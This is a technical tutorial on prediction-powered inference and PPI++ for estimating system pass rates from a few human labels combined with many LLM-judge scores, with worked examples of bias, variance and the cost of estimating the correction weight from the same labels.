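# Prediction-powered inference for evaluating machine-learning systems with few human labels: split-sample and cross-fitted estimators and their mean-squared error

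## Estimating performance from few human labels and many automatic scores

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method for estimating an average from a few trusted measurements and many automatic predictions of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and researchers now use it to evaluate machine-learning systems. People judge a few of a system's outputs, a language model scores many more, and PPI uses the human judgments to correct the average automatic score. The usual version also multiplies the automatic scores by a weight that depends on how closely they track the human judgments. The evaluator has to estimate that weight from the same human judgments, and with only 20 or 50 of them, how the evaluator divides them between estimating the weight and correcting the average affects the accuracy of the result.

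Automatic scores with little or no human checking are now common. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-processing conferences. The share that used a language model as a judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, passing the 43% that used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers compared the judge with people. *Never Truly Out of Fashion* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek, 2026) searched a larger set of papers for keywords and found far fewer uses of judges, partly because its search patterns were strict. Even so, 38.6% of the papers that used a judge reported no human evaluation. In medicine, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 36 of 49 studies reported no test of the judge for bias.

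### The problem and its terms

Suppose a team wants to know what share of a system's outputs are good enough. A qualified reader marks an output 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. This mark is the human label, Y, and its average over all the outputs in question is the quantity to estimate, θ. Reading takes time, so the team can collect perhaps 20 to 100 human labels. A language model can predict the label of any output at very little cost, and its prediction is the judge score, F. Human labels are available for n outputs, and another N outputs, usually many more, have only a judge score. The judge also scores the n labelled outputs, so the team can compare its scores with the human labels there.

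Budgets of this size are common. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports that 69% of the human evaluations in papers from one large 2019 conference covered 100 items or fewer, while 18% covered more than 200. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) gives a median of 100 generated texts. In a smaller recent example, Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) demonstrates a software package on 80 items per system, 25 of them with human labels. The package reports no judge-corrected statistics with fewer than 15 labels.

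PPI treats the human label as the truth, but annotators make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates, when computed against fallible labels, describe its agreement with the annotator. In that case θ is the average verdict of these particular annotators, and estimating actual correctness also requires knowing how often they err.

### A running example

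Let the judge pass 80% of the system's outputs. Of the outputs it passes, 90% are truly good, meaning that a human would pass them. Of the outputs it fails, 60% are truly bad. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, describe a pass/fail judge by the same three quantities, which together fix the share of outputs in every combination of judge score and human label:

| | Human label 1 | Human label 0 | Total |
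|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Judge score 0 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The true pass rate θ is therefore 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, but the team does not know this. The judge's pass rate is the only quantity in the table that the team can learn easily, because thousands of judge scores give a close estimate of it.

To draw conclusions about the unlabelled outputs, the team must select the outputs for labelling at random from the same pool. Mani and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled outputs have the same distribution. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) express the assumption in terms of missing data, requiring that whether an output gets a human label depend on neither the label it would receive nor the judge score.

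A well-meaning evaluator can break this rule by sending annotators the doubtful cases. If annotators saw only outputs that the judge had failed, their labels would average 0.40. If half the outputs they saw had passed and half had failed, the average would be 0.65. Labels from an earlier version of the system, or from an easier set of questions, cause the same problem. In simulations of PPI-corrected significance tests, Arawjo found that the false positive rate stayed close to its target under random labelling, and that the tests did worse when the labelling was not random.

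### Averaging the human labels

The classical estimator is the plain average of the n human labels:

θ̂ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n

The classical estimator, the mean of the human labels, ignores the judge. Statisticians evaluate an estimator by imagining that they draw the sample many times and apply the estimator each time. Its bias is the average of the resulting estimates minus the true value θ. The classical estimator has zero bias, although its estimate from any one sample may be far off. The bias is zero because, under random labelling, each label averages to θ across samples, and so does the mean of the labels.

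The variance measures that scatter as the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. In the running example, a human label equals 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so its mean is 0.8. The value 1 is 0.2 from the mean and the value 0 is 0.8 from it, which gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. For any pass/fail label with mean θ, the variance is θ(1 − θ).

The variance of a sum of n independent labels is n times the variance of one. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

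Var(θ̂) = Var(Y) / n.

With n = 20, the variance is 0.16 / 20 = 0.008. Its square root, the standard error, is about 0.089, so a system that truly passes 80% of the time will quite often get an estimate as far off as 71% or 89%. With n = 100, the standard error is 0.04. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, because it shrinks with the square root of n.

This is a serious limit when the systems being compared perform similarly. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) calculated how often a human evaluation of text summaries would detect a real difference between two systems. For systems one to two points apart on ROUGE, a word-overlap score, an evaluation of 100 summaries would detect the difference about one time in five, and an evaluation of 500 would detect it about half the time.

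### Averaging the judge scores

The other simple option is to ignore the human labels and report the share of outputs that the judge passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this as common practice. This estimate has little sampling error. In the running example, the variance of a single judge score is also 0.16, so with N = 10,000 the standard error of the average is 0.004.

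In the running example, the judge-only average settles at the true pass rate, 0.80, but only by luck. The judge wrongly passes 8% of outputs and wrongly fails another 8%, so the two kinds of error cancel.

They stop cancelling when the same judge scores a different system. The columns of the table give the judge's error rates for outputs of known quality. It passes 0.72 of the 0.80 that are good, which is a sensitivity of 90%, and it fails 0.12 of the 0.20 that are bad, a specificity of 60%. (These match the earlier 90% and 60% only because the judge and the humans happen to pass the same share.) If the two rates carry over to the new system, the judge-only average settles at a value that Chen and colleagues write out for any pass/fail judge:

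sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

For a weaker system with θ = 0.50, this is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65, a bias of 0.15. The bias doesn't depend on the number of scored outputs, so scoring more of them only brings the average closer to 0.65. With fixed error rates, an imperfect judge like this one gives the right average at only one true pass rate, which is 0.80 in the running example. The example judge in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* passes 30% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones, so its average is right only at 0.75. It overestimates the pass rate of systems below that point and underestimates it for systems above.

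Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, describe the same choice in machine translation, between a human-only estimate that is unbiased but noisy and an automatic one that is precise and usually biased. Mean-squared error (MSE) puts the two faults on one scale. It is the expected squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. For the weaker system, where a human label has variance 0.25 and a judge score about 0.23, the figures are:

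| Estimate of θ = 0.50 | Bias | Variance | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human labels | 0 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 100 human labels | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 judge scores | 0.15 | 0.00002 | 0.0225 |
| 1,000,000 judge scores | 0.15 | 0.0000002 | 0.0225 |

Twenty human labels give a more accurate estimate than a million judge scores, and even twelve would be enough. But for the first system, where the judge's errors cancel, 10,000 judge scores give a far more accurate estimate than any number of human labels the team could afford. Without human labels, the team cannot tell which situation it is in.

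Judge errors also distort comparisons between systems. The true gap between the two systems is 30 percentage points, but the judge-only averages of 0.80 and 0.65 differ by only half that. These averages still rank the systems correctly, but the ranking can be wrong if the judge's error rates differ between systems. For example, suppose two systems both truly pass 80% of the time, but the second writes longer and more confident answers, which language-model judges tend to favour. If the judge therefore catches only 40% of the second system's bad outputs instead of 60%, that system scores 0.84 against 0.80. With 10,000 judge scores for each system, the gap is more than seven times its standard error, and any ordinary significance test would indicate a difference that does not exist.

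Researchers often defend using raw judge scores by showing that the judge agrees well with people on a small sample. Arawjo tested this defence by simulation. On rating scales, for most measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, a range usually called "almost perfect", and returned to normal only above 0.99. For pass/fail scores, higher agreement lowered the risk but did not remove it.

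### Covariance and correlation

A judge whose average is wrong may still carry information about which outputs are better than others. Covariance measures this. For each output, take the distance of the human label from its mean and the distance of the judge score from its mean, multiply them, and average the products over all outputs. An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

Cov(Y, F) = average of Y × F − (average of Y) × (average of F)

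For pass/fail scores, Y × F is 1 only when the human and the judge both pass an output, which happens for 72% of the outputs in the running example. The covariance is 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.08. If the judge instead passed 80% of outputs at random, both would pass an output 64% of the time, and the covariance would be zero.

Covariance depends on the units. If the judge gave 0 or 100 points in place of 0 or 1, the covariance would be 8 with no gain in information. The Pearson correlation, ρ, removes the units by dividing the covariance by the standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) of Y and F. In the running example both are √0.16 = 0.4, so

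ρ = 0.08 / (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.5.

Correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, differs from the share of outputs on which judge and human agree. Here that share is 0.72 + 0.12 = 84%, while the correlation is 0.5. A judge that passed every output without reading it would still agree with the humans 80% of the time, but its scores would not help distinguish good outputs from bad. A high correlation also doesn't rule out bias. If a judge on a ten-point scale scored every output exactly one point too high, its scores would have a correlation of 1 with the human scores, but their average would be one point too high.

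PPI uses the correlation and corrects for the bias separately. If the judge passes well over 80% of the outputs in the labelled sample, the sample probably contains more than its share of good ones, and PPI lowers the human average to compensate. The right size of the adjustment depends on the covariance between Y and F, which the team can estimate only from outputs that have both. With 20 labels in the running example, the team can expect fewer than two outputs that the judge wrongly passed, fewer than two that it wrongly failed, and two or three that judge and human both failed.

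## How the correction works when the weight is fixed in advance

PPI compares the judge's average on the labelled outputs with its average on the unlabelled ones, and moves the human average by a multiple of the difference:

θ̂(λ) = mean of Y on labelled outputs + λ × (mean of F on unlabelled outputs − mean of F on labelled outputs)

Suppose that in the running example the humans pass 17 of 20 labelled outputs, and the judge passes 18 of the same 20 and 80% of 10,000 unlabelled outputs. The human average is 0.85, and the difference in brackets is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10, so a positive weight lowers the estimate. A weight of 0.5 gives 0.80, and a weight of 1 gives 0.75. A weight of 0 gives the classical estimate, 0.85.

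When λ = 1, the estimate equals the judge's average on the unlabelled outputs minus its average error on the labelled ones, which here is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents the method in this form and calls the average error the "rectifier". Any other weight gives λ times the plain PPI estimate plus 1 − λ times the classical estimate.

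Throughout this section, λ is a number that the team picked before seeing any labels.

### Why a bad judge causes no bias

Under random labelling, the human average has expected value θ. The judge's two averages have the same expected value as each other, because the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same pool. Their difference therefore has expected value zero, and so does any fixed multiple of it. Adding that multiple to the human average gives an estimate whose expected value is still θ.

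The argument does not depend on the judge's quality, which affects only how noisy the estimate is. It holds even for a judge that scores at random, or one that passes every bad output and fails every good one. It also holds for any number of labelled and unlabelled outputs, which Chen and colleagues prove for pass/fail labels.

The argument requires the judge to behave the same way on both groups of outputs. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) points out that companies sometimes update their language models without notice. If one version of the judge scored the labelled outputs and a later, more lenient version scored the rest, the two averages would have different expected values, and the estimate would be biased by λ times the difference. The argument also requires that the team did not train the judge on these labels.

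A comparison of two systems needs a separate correction for each. Mozer shows this for randomised trials in which a model scores the essays of a treated and an untreated group. Pooling the labels of both groups into one correction shifts both averages by the same amount, so the error in the gap between them remains. The earlier pair of equally good systems, which the judge passed 84% and 80% of the time, would still appear to be four percentage points apart after a pooled correction with λ = 1, however many labels were used.

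### The variance for any fixed weight

To find the variance, group the terms by the outputs they come from:

θ̂(λ) = λ × (mean of F on unlabelled outputs) + (mean of Y − λF on labelled outputs)

The two parts use separate outputs, so they are independent and their variances add up:

Var(θ̂(λ)) = λ² Var(F) / N + Var(Y − λF) / n

Expanding the variance of Y − λF gives

Var(θ̂(λ)) = Var(Y)/n − 2λ Cov(Y, F)/n + λ² Var(F) (1/n + 1/N).

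The term Var(Y)/n is the variance of the classical estimator. The covariance term is the reduction in variance when the judge's scores are positively correlated with the human labels. The last term is the variance that the judge's scores add, and it grows with the square of the weight.

Plain PPI sets λ = 1. When N is very large, its variance is Var(Y − F)/n, so it beats the classical estimator only if Y − F varies less than Y does. This requires Var(F) < 2 Cov(Y, F). Because the covariance equals ρ times the two standard deviations, the condition becomes

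ρ > ½ × (standard deviation of F) / (standard deviation of Y).

In the running example both standard deviations are 0.4, so plain PPI helps only if the correlation exceeds 0.5, and it is exactly 0.5. In the table of outcomes, Y − F equals 1 for 8% of outputs, −1 for another 8%, and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.16, the same as Y's. Plain PPI therefore gains no precision from a judge that agrees with the humans on 84% of outputs. With N = 10,000, the judge even makes the estimate very slightly less precise, because its average on the unlabelled outputs has a small sampling error.

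For the weaker system, which has a true pass rate of 50%, the judge-only average was 15 points too high, yet plain PPI does better than for the stronger one. The correlation of about 0.52 exceeds the break-even point of about 0.48, so the variance falls by 9%. PPI removes the judge's bias in both cases, and the remaining error depends on how well the judge separates good outputs from bad.

### The best weight

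As a function of λ, the variance is a parabola with its lowest point at

λ* = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/N) Var(F)).

For large N, this weight is Cov(Y, F)/Var(F), the slope of the line that best predicts the human label from the judge score. For a pass/fail judge, the slope is the human pass rate among outputs the judge passed minus the rate among those it failed. In the running example this is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so each extra judge pass in the labelled sample comes with half an extra good output on average. In the sample of 20, the judge passed 18 outputs, two more than is typical, so the sample probably contains one good output too many. Subtracting one, rather than the two that plain PPI subtracts, lowers the count of good outputs from 17 to 16, for an estimate of 0.80.

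Substituting λ* into the variance gives

Var(θ̂(λ*)) = (Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)).

Both estimators are unbiased, so their mean-squared errors equal their variances. The relative error R is therefore 1 − ρ² × N/(n + N), which approaches 1 − ρ² as N grows. In the running example it is 0.75. The table shows how R and the standard error with 20 labels change with the weight, for very large N:

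| Weight λ | Relative error R | Standard error, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (classical) | 1.00 | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 (best) | 0.75 | 0.077 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| 1 (plain PPI) | 1.00 | 0.089 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.118 |

Every weight between zero and twice the best weight improves on the classical estimator. Cortinovis and Caron (2025) give this range in *FAB-PPI* for the case where the mean judge score is known. A weight of the wrong sign always does worse than the classical estimator. A moderate error in the size of the weight has little effect because the parabola is flat near its lowest point. A weight 50% too high or too low still achieves three quarters of the possible gain.

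The best weight also adjusts for the scale of the judge scores. If the judge gave scores of 0 or 100 instead of 0 or 1, the best weight would shrink from 0.5 to 0.005 and R would stay at 0.75, but plain PPI would be useless. If high judge scores go with bad outputs, the best weight is negative and the scores are still useful.

Chen and colleagues show that, for pass/fail labels and scores and large samples, PPI with the best weight reaches the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can have. They compare it with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, an older method that estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the labels and solves for the pass rate that would produce the observed judge average. In the running example, their large-sample formula gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator three times the variance of the plain human average. For graded scores, a curve relating the judge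 score to the expected human label can work better than a single weight.

### The effective number of labels

Dividing n by R gives the number of human labels that would be equally accurate without a judge. For very large N and the best weight, 100 labels are worth the following:

| Correlation ρ | Relative error R | Effective number of labels | Labels needed to match 100 without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
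| 0.3 | 0.91 | 110 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 133 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 196 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 526 | 19 |

The last column uses a rule of thumb from Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*: a judge reduces the number of labels needed by about ρ², expressed as a percentage. They note that many software packages report the predictor's mean-squared error instead of ρ². Dividing that error by the variance of Y and subtracting the result from one gives a figure that is never larger than ρ² and can be much smaller. In the running example, the judge's mean-squared error and the variance of Y are both 0.16, so this figure is zero although ρ² is 0.25. A team that used it to plan a study would collect more labels than it needs.

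Adding more judge scores has quickly diminishing returns. Using as many unlabelled outputs as labelled ones achieves half of the possible gain from the judge, and using ten times as many unlabelled as labelled outputs achieves 91%. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) applies the same calculation to opinion surveys, for an outcome with variance 1 and a true difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Its formula gives 1,000 survey answers plus 10,000 predictions an effective sample size of about 2,170 if ρ² is 0.6. The expected test statistic then corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the survey alone. Increasing the number of predictions to 100,000 would raise the effective sample size only to about 2,460.

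Papers define N differently, which changes their formulas. Here N counts only the outputs without human labels. Mozer uses N for all outputs, including the labelled ones, and compares the judge's average over all of them with its average on the labelled ones. The best weight is then Cov(Y, F)/Var(F). In the running example, with 100 labelled and 400 unlabelled outputs, the weight is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 under the convention used here. Under Mozer's it is 0.5, but it multiplies a difference that is only 80% as large, because the labelled outputs make up a fifth of the overall average, so the estimate is the same. The survey paper writes the variance, in the present notation, as ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n. This is the variance at the best weight if N counts all outputs, or at the slightly larger weight Cov(Y, F)/Var(F) if N counts only the unlabelled ones.

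### An upper limit on the saving

A judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.9 with human labels would cut the number of labels needed by four fifths, but such judges are hard to find where evaluators most want them. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) study the evaluation of a new system that may be better than its judge. They prove that, in this setting, no method of correcting the judge can improve the estimate more than doubling the number of human labels would.

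The proof assumes that labels and scores are pass/fail, that the labelled outputs are drawn uniformly at random, and that methods see only the labels and scores, not the content of the outputs. Under these conditions, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than PPI with the best weight, so the effective number of labels cannot exceed n/(1 − ρ²). If the judge also agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but at a rate no higher than the system's own pass rate, then ρ² is at most 0.5, which limits the gain to a factor of two.

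A judge that passes every output agrees with the humans exactly as often as the system is right. Under its assumption about agreement, the theorem therefore covers judges that agree with the humans no more often than this trivial judge does. A judge in this group can still be informative. Suppose that a system is right 99% of the time, and that the judge catches every bad output but wrongly fails an equal number of good ones. Its agreement is 99%, the same as the trivial judge's, but ρ² is 0.495, so the human labels count almost double.

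Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the task. When a judge checks yes/no answers by answering the questions itself, its rate of agreement with human labels equals its own accuracy, so the assumption always holds for a judge less accurate than the system. When checking an answer is much easier than producing one, even a weak model may agree with people more often than the system succeeds. For such cases, Dorner and colleagues extend the limit on the gain to 2/ε, where ε is the judge's error rate divided by the system's. In the running example, the judge errs on 16% of outputs and the system on 20%, so ε is 0.8 and the limit is 2.5, while the actual gain is 1.33.

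Measured correlations gave similar results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues replaced the answer key with the judge model's own answers. The best possible gain stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between pairs of chatbot answers, the gain with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some systems but never reached it. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a plain right or wrong raised the gain throughout, and took it slightly above two for one system somewhat weaker than the judge. These models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the system, so a better judge helps little if the systems under evaluation have improved as much.

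The limit does not hold for every design. A team can divide the outputs into groups and sample each group separately, but in the paper's tests this rarely gained more than a factor of two over ordinary stratified sampling. Larger savings are also possible for weak systems and for tasks with enough data to train a specialised judge.

### Where the method comes from

Survey statisticians have used this correction since the 1970s. They often have census or administrative records for a whole population but can interview only a small part of it. They predict every person's answer from the records, average the predictions, and correct that average by the mean prediction error among the people interviewed. Mozer shows that this "difference estimator", which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman described in 1976, has the same formula as plain PPI. The generalised regression estimator from the same literature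 multiplies the predictions by a regression slope and has the same formula as PPI++.

Mozer argues that work on PPI has not fully acknowledged these origins, though the original PPI paper does state that its estimator of a mean is the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues added a general method that also covers medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients, and that accepts any machine-learning model as the predictor.

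Survey sampling usually estimates the average over one fixed, finite population, while work on PPI treats the outputs as draws from an unlimited supply. A team that only wants the pass rate on a benchmark of 500 questions is estimating a finite-population average. If it labels 100 of the 500 answers, the variance is a fifth lower than the usual formula for an unlimited supply gives, and if it labels all 500, there is no sampling error. A team that wants to know how the system will do on future questions of the same kind doesn't get this reduction.

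Researchers who run computer simulations call this correction a control variate. To estimate the mean of one quantity, they record a second quantity whose true mean they know, and use its deviation from that mean to adjust the estimate. In PPI the judge score is the control variate, and the unlabelled outputs supply its mean. Mani and colleagues note that simulation researchers also knew that estimating the weight from the same sample can inflate the variance, and proposed splitting the sample to address this.

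Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, applied control variates to evaluating text-generating systems. They collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and of answers to questions, and combined them with automatic scores such as ROUGE. The method reduced the cost of evaluation by only 7–13%, partly because the automatic scores correlated weakly with the human judgments. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE and the human judgments was 0.31.

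Disagreement among annotators also limited the gain. Chaganty and colleagues separate the variation in true quality from the variation between annotators who judge the same output. For the overall quality of summaries, the two were equally large. Even an automatic score that matched true quality perfectly could at best have halved the number of judgments needed for a given precision, because it cannot predict the annotators' noise. When annotators edited the summaries instead of rating them, the ratio of annotator noise to variation in quality fell to about a third. Here Y includes the annotator's noise, so the noise lowers ρ and the formula for R already accounts for it.

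### What PPI++ guarantees

The best weight depends on a covariance that nobody knows in advance. In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) estimate the weight from the data and call this step power tuning. They replace Cov(Y, F) with the covariance in the labelled sample, and Var(F) with the variance of the judge scores over all outputs. They write that the resulting confidence intervals "always improve on classical intervals".

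They tested this by simulation, drawing human labels from a normal distribution with variance 1 and adding noise to each label to produce the prediction. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2, and each dataset contained 10,000 unlabelled outputs. For large N, the relative error of plain PPI at these noise levels is 0.01, 1 and 4 by the formulas above, compared with about 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8 for the best weight. The simulated intervals followed this pattern, with PPI++ performing about as well as plain PPI when the noise was low, close to the classical estimator when it was high, and clearly better than both in between.

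The mathematical guarantee concerns a limit. The number of labels n grows without bound, the ratio n/N settles at some fixed value r, which may be zero, and the estimated weight converges to λ*. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the error of PPI++, multiplied by √n, then approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + r)).

This is at most Var(Y), the corresponding value for the classical estimator, and equals it when the judge scores are uncorrelated with the human labels.

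If the team knew λ*, the inequality would hold exactly for any number of labels, even 20. For a useless judge, λ* is zero, so PPI would reproduce the human average. But a weight estimated from 20 labels will rarely be exactly zero, and the theorem does not bound the harm from a wrong weight at any finite n. As Mani and colleagues point out, PPI++ is most valuable when labels are scarce, which is also when this guarantee is weakest.

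## Estimating the weight on the same labels that enter the average

Evaluators usually estimate the PPI++ weight from all n labels and then form the average from the same n. This is the same-sample estimator, which some papers call single-sample PPI++. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends PPI++ to several judges with different costs. It reuses the labels in this way because the method is easy to implement and worked well in the paper's experiments. Reusing the labels introduces a small bias and tends to make the reported standard error too low.

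### The algorithm

Write Ȳ and F̄ for the average human label and the average judge score on the labelled outputs. To estimate an average, Angelopoulos and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Compute the sample covariance on the labelled outputs, Ĉ = Σ(Yᵢ − Ȳ)(Fᵢ − F̄) / (n − 1).
2. Compute the variance of the judge scores over all n + N outputs.
3. Divide Ĉ by (1 + n/N) times that variance. This gives the estimated weight, λ̂.
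4. Insert λ̂ into the PPI formula in place of λ.

The confidence interval uses the variance formula for a fixed weight. This formula divides the sample variance of Y − λ̂F on the labelled outputs by n, then adds λ̂² times the variance of the judge scores divided by N. The reported standard error is the square root of this sum.

In the earlier sample of 20, the humans passed 17 outputs and the judge passed 18. Those totals do not determine the weight, which also depends on how many outputs both of them passed. With 10,000 unlabelled outputs, of which the judge passes 80%, the possible results are:

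| Outputs passed by both | Estimated weight | Estimate | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.10 | 0.860 | 0.081 |
| 16 | 0.23 | 0.827 | 0.078 |
| 17 | 0.56 | 0.794 | 0.057 |

The best weight in the running example is 0.5. One more or one fewer joint pass moves the estimated weight by about a third, and in the first row the estimate has the wrong sign. The standard deviation of the estimated weight is 0.31 with 20 labels and still 0.14 with 100, according to a formula that Mani and colleagues derive for the sampling error of a covariance.

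### The weight as a regression slope

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, explain the noise by treating the weight as a regression coefficient. For large N, the best weight is the slope of the line that predicts the human label from the judge score. The team has to fit that line by least squares to only n points, one for each labelled output. The least-squares slope is unbiased under the usual assumptions, but it varies widely from sample to sample when n is small.

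The PPI estimate is the height of the fitted least-squares line at μF, the judge's overall average. The line passes through the point (F̄, Ȳ), so moving along it from F̄ to μF changes the height by the slope times (μF − F̄), which is the PPI correction. An error in the slope therefore changes the estimate little when F̄ is close to μF, and more when the labelled sample is unusual and F̄ is far from μF.

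Eyre and Madras prefer to describe the weight as a regression slope. It is commonly described as a setting between 0 and 1, but the best weight, like any slope, can lie outside that range. They point out that an open-source implementation of PPI++ nevertheless clips the weight to between 0 and 1. The implementation also divides the covariance by n instead of n − 1, which shrinks the weight by 5% when n = 20. Both choices tend to make the weight smaller, which may help when labels are few. Deliberate shrinkage, such as ridge regression, reduces the weight further.

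Papers also differ in which variance they divide the covariance by. In their analysis of the bias, Cowen-Breen and colleagues use the variance of the judge scores on the labelled outputs only, which gives the ordinary regression slope. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the variance of the scores on all outputs, and Mani and colleagues assume N is so large that the evaluator knows Var(F) exactly. The choice affects both the bias and the error.

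### The bias

For very large N, the error of the same-sample estimator is

(Ȳ − θ) + λ̂(μF − F̄).

The first part averages to zero over repeated samples. The second part would too if the weight were chosen in advance, but λ̂ and F̄ now come from the same outputs and can be correlated. The 2026 paper *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* describes the same problem in randomised experiments, where coefficients estimated from the data are correlated with the control variates, which introduces a bias.

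Because F̄ has expected value μF, the bias equals −Cov(λ̂, F̄), or −Cov(Ĉ, F̄)/Var(F) when Var(F) is known. To work this out, let y = Y − θ and f = F − μF, so that both average to zero. The sample covariance is then

Ĉ = (1/n) Σ yᵢfᵢ − (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ yᵢfⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different outputs i and j. Multiply this by F̄ − μF = (1/n) Σ fₖ and take the expected value term by term. The outputs are independent, so a term vanishes whenever some output contributes only one factor to it. That removes the whole second sum and leaves only the n terms yᵢfᵢ × fᵢ, each with coefficient 1/n². Hence Cov(Ĉ, F̄) = E[yf²]/n, and

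bias = −E[(Y − θ)(F − μF)²] / (n Var(F)).

Expanding the square turns the expectation into Cov(Y, F²) − 2μF Cov(Y, F). Mani and colleagues state the result in this form as Proposition 4.5. Chaganty and colleagues had already shown that the bias of a similar estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but they did not give its exact size.

If the data are symmetric about their means, as Gaussian data are, any pair of deviations of y and f from their means is as likely as the same pair with both signs reversed. The expectation is then zero, and so is the bias. For a pass/fail judge with pass rate p, the formula simplifies to λ*(2p − 1)/n, so the bias is zero when the judge passes half of the outputs. In the running example, the bias is 0.5 × 0.6/n = 0.3/n, or 0.015 with 20 labels.

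The bias is upward here because the judge rarely fails an output, and samples with more fails tend to have a larger covariance. When a sample has too many fails, F̄ is too low, and the estimator corrects upward with a large weight. When a sample has too few, the estimator should correct downward, but the weight is usually small. If the judge passes all 20 labelled outputs, the sample covariance is zero and the estimator makes no correction.

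A bias of 0.015 is small beside the classical standard error of 0.089, and its square makes up about 3% of the mean-squared error. The bias also shrinks faster than the standard error as n grows. But it could matter to a team that averages many small evaluations. Over 100 evaluations like this one, each with its own 20 labels, the standard error of the overall average falls below 0.01, while the bias stays at 0.015.

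Collecting more judge scores increases the bias. Cowen-Breen and colleagues find that, with n fixed, the bias grows in proportion to N/(n + N) and approaches a limit as N increases. When there are few unlabelled outputs, the factor 1 + n/N keeps both the weight and the bias small. If Var(F) is known, the bias in the running example with 20 labels is 0.0075 for N = 20, about 0.014 for N = 200, and 0.015 in the limit. The variance falls as N grows, so the confidence interval narrows around a slightly biased estimate. Cowen-Breen and colleagues attribute a slight loss of coverage at large budgets in one of their experiments to this effect.

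Because they use the ordinary regression slope, the limit in their analysis is the covariance between a labelled output's judge score and the fitted slope. They note that this covariance is not zero in general. It is zero if the expected human label is a linear function of the judge score, because the slope then has the right average whatever the labelled scores are. A pass/fail judge always meets this condition, since a line can pass through any two points. Dividing by the labelled-sample variance would therefore remove nearly all of the bias in the running example. With 20 labels, a bias of about 0.001 would remain, because the slope is undefined in the 1% of samples where the judge passes every labelled output, and the evaluator would have to use a weight of zero for those samples.

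### The mean-squared error for Gaussian data

Squaring the error gives three terms:

(Ȳ − θ)² + 2λ̂(Ȳ − θ)(μF − F̄) + λ̂²(μF − F̄)².

The first term has expected value Var(Y)/n. The other two are difficult to evaluate because λ̂ depends on the same labels as the averages. For Gaussian data, however, sample means are independent of sample variances and covariances, so λ̂ is independent of the errors in Ȳ and F̄, even though all three are computed from the same outputs.

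Independence lets each expected value split into a product. The second term becomes −2λ* Cov(Y, F)/n, and the third becomes E[λ̂²] Var(F)/n. Since E[λ̂²] = λ*² + Var(λ̂), the sum is

MSE = (Var(Y)/n)(1 − ρ²) + Var(λ̂) Var(F)/n.

The first part is the error with the best weight. The second is the cost of estimating that weight, and it follows from the parabola for fixed weights. A weight that misses λ* by some amount adds the square of that amount times Var(F)/n to the variance, and the average squared miss is Var(λ̂). For Gaussian data,

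Var(λ̂) = (Var(Y)/Var(F)) × (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1).

Substituting this and dividing by Var(Y)/n gives the relative error that Mani and colleagues prove in their Proposition 4.1:

R = 1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1).

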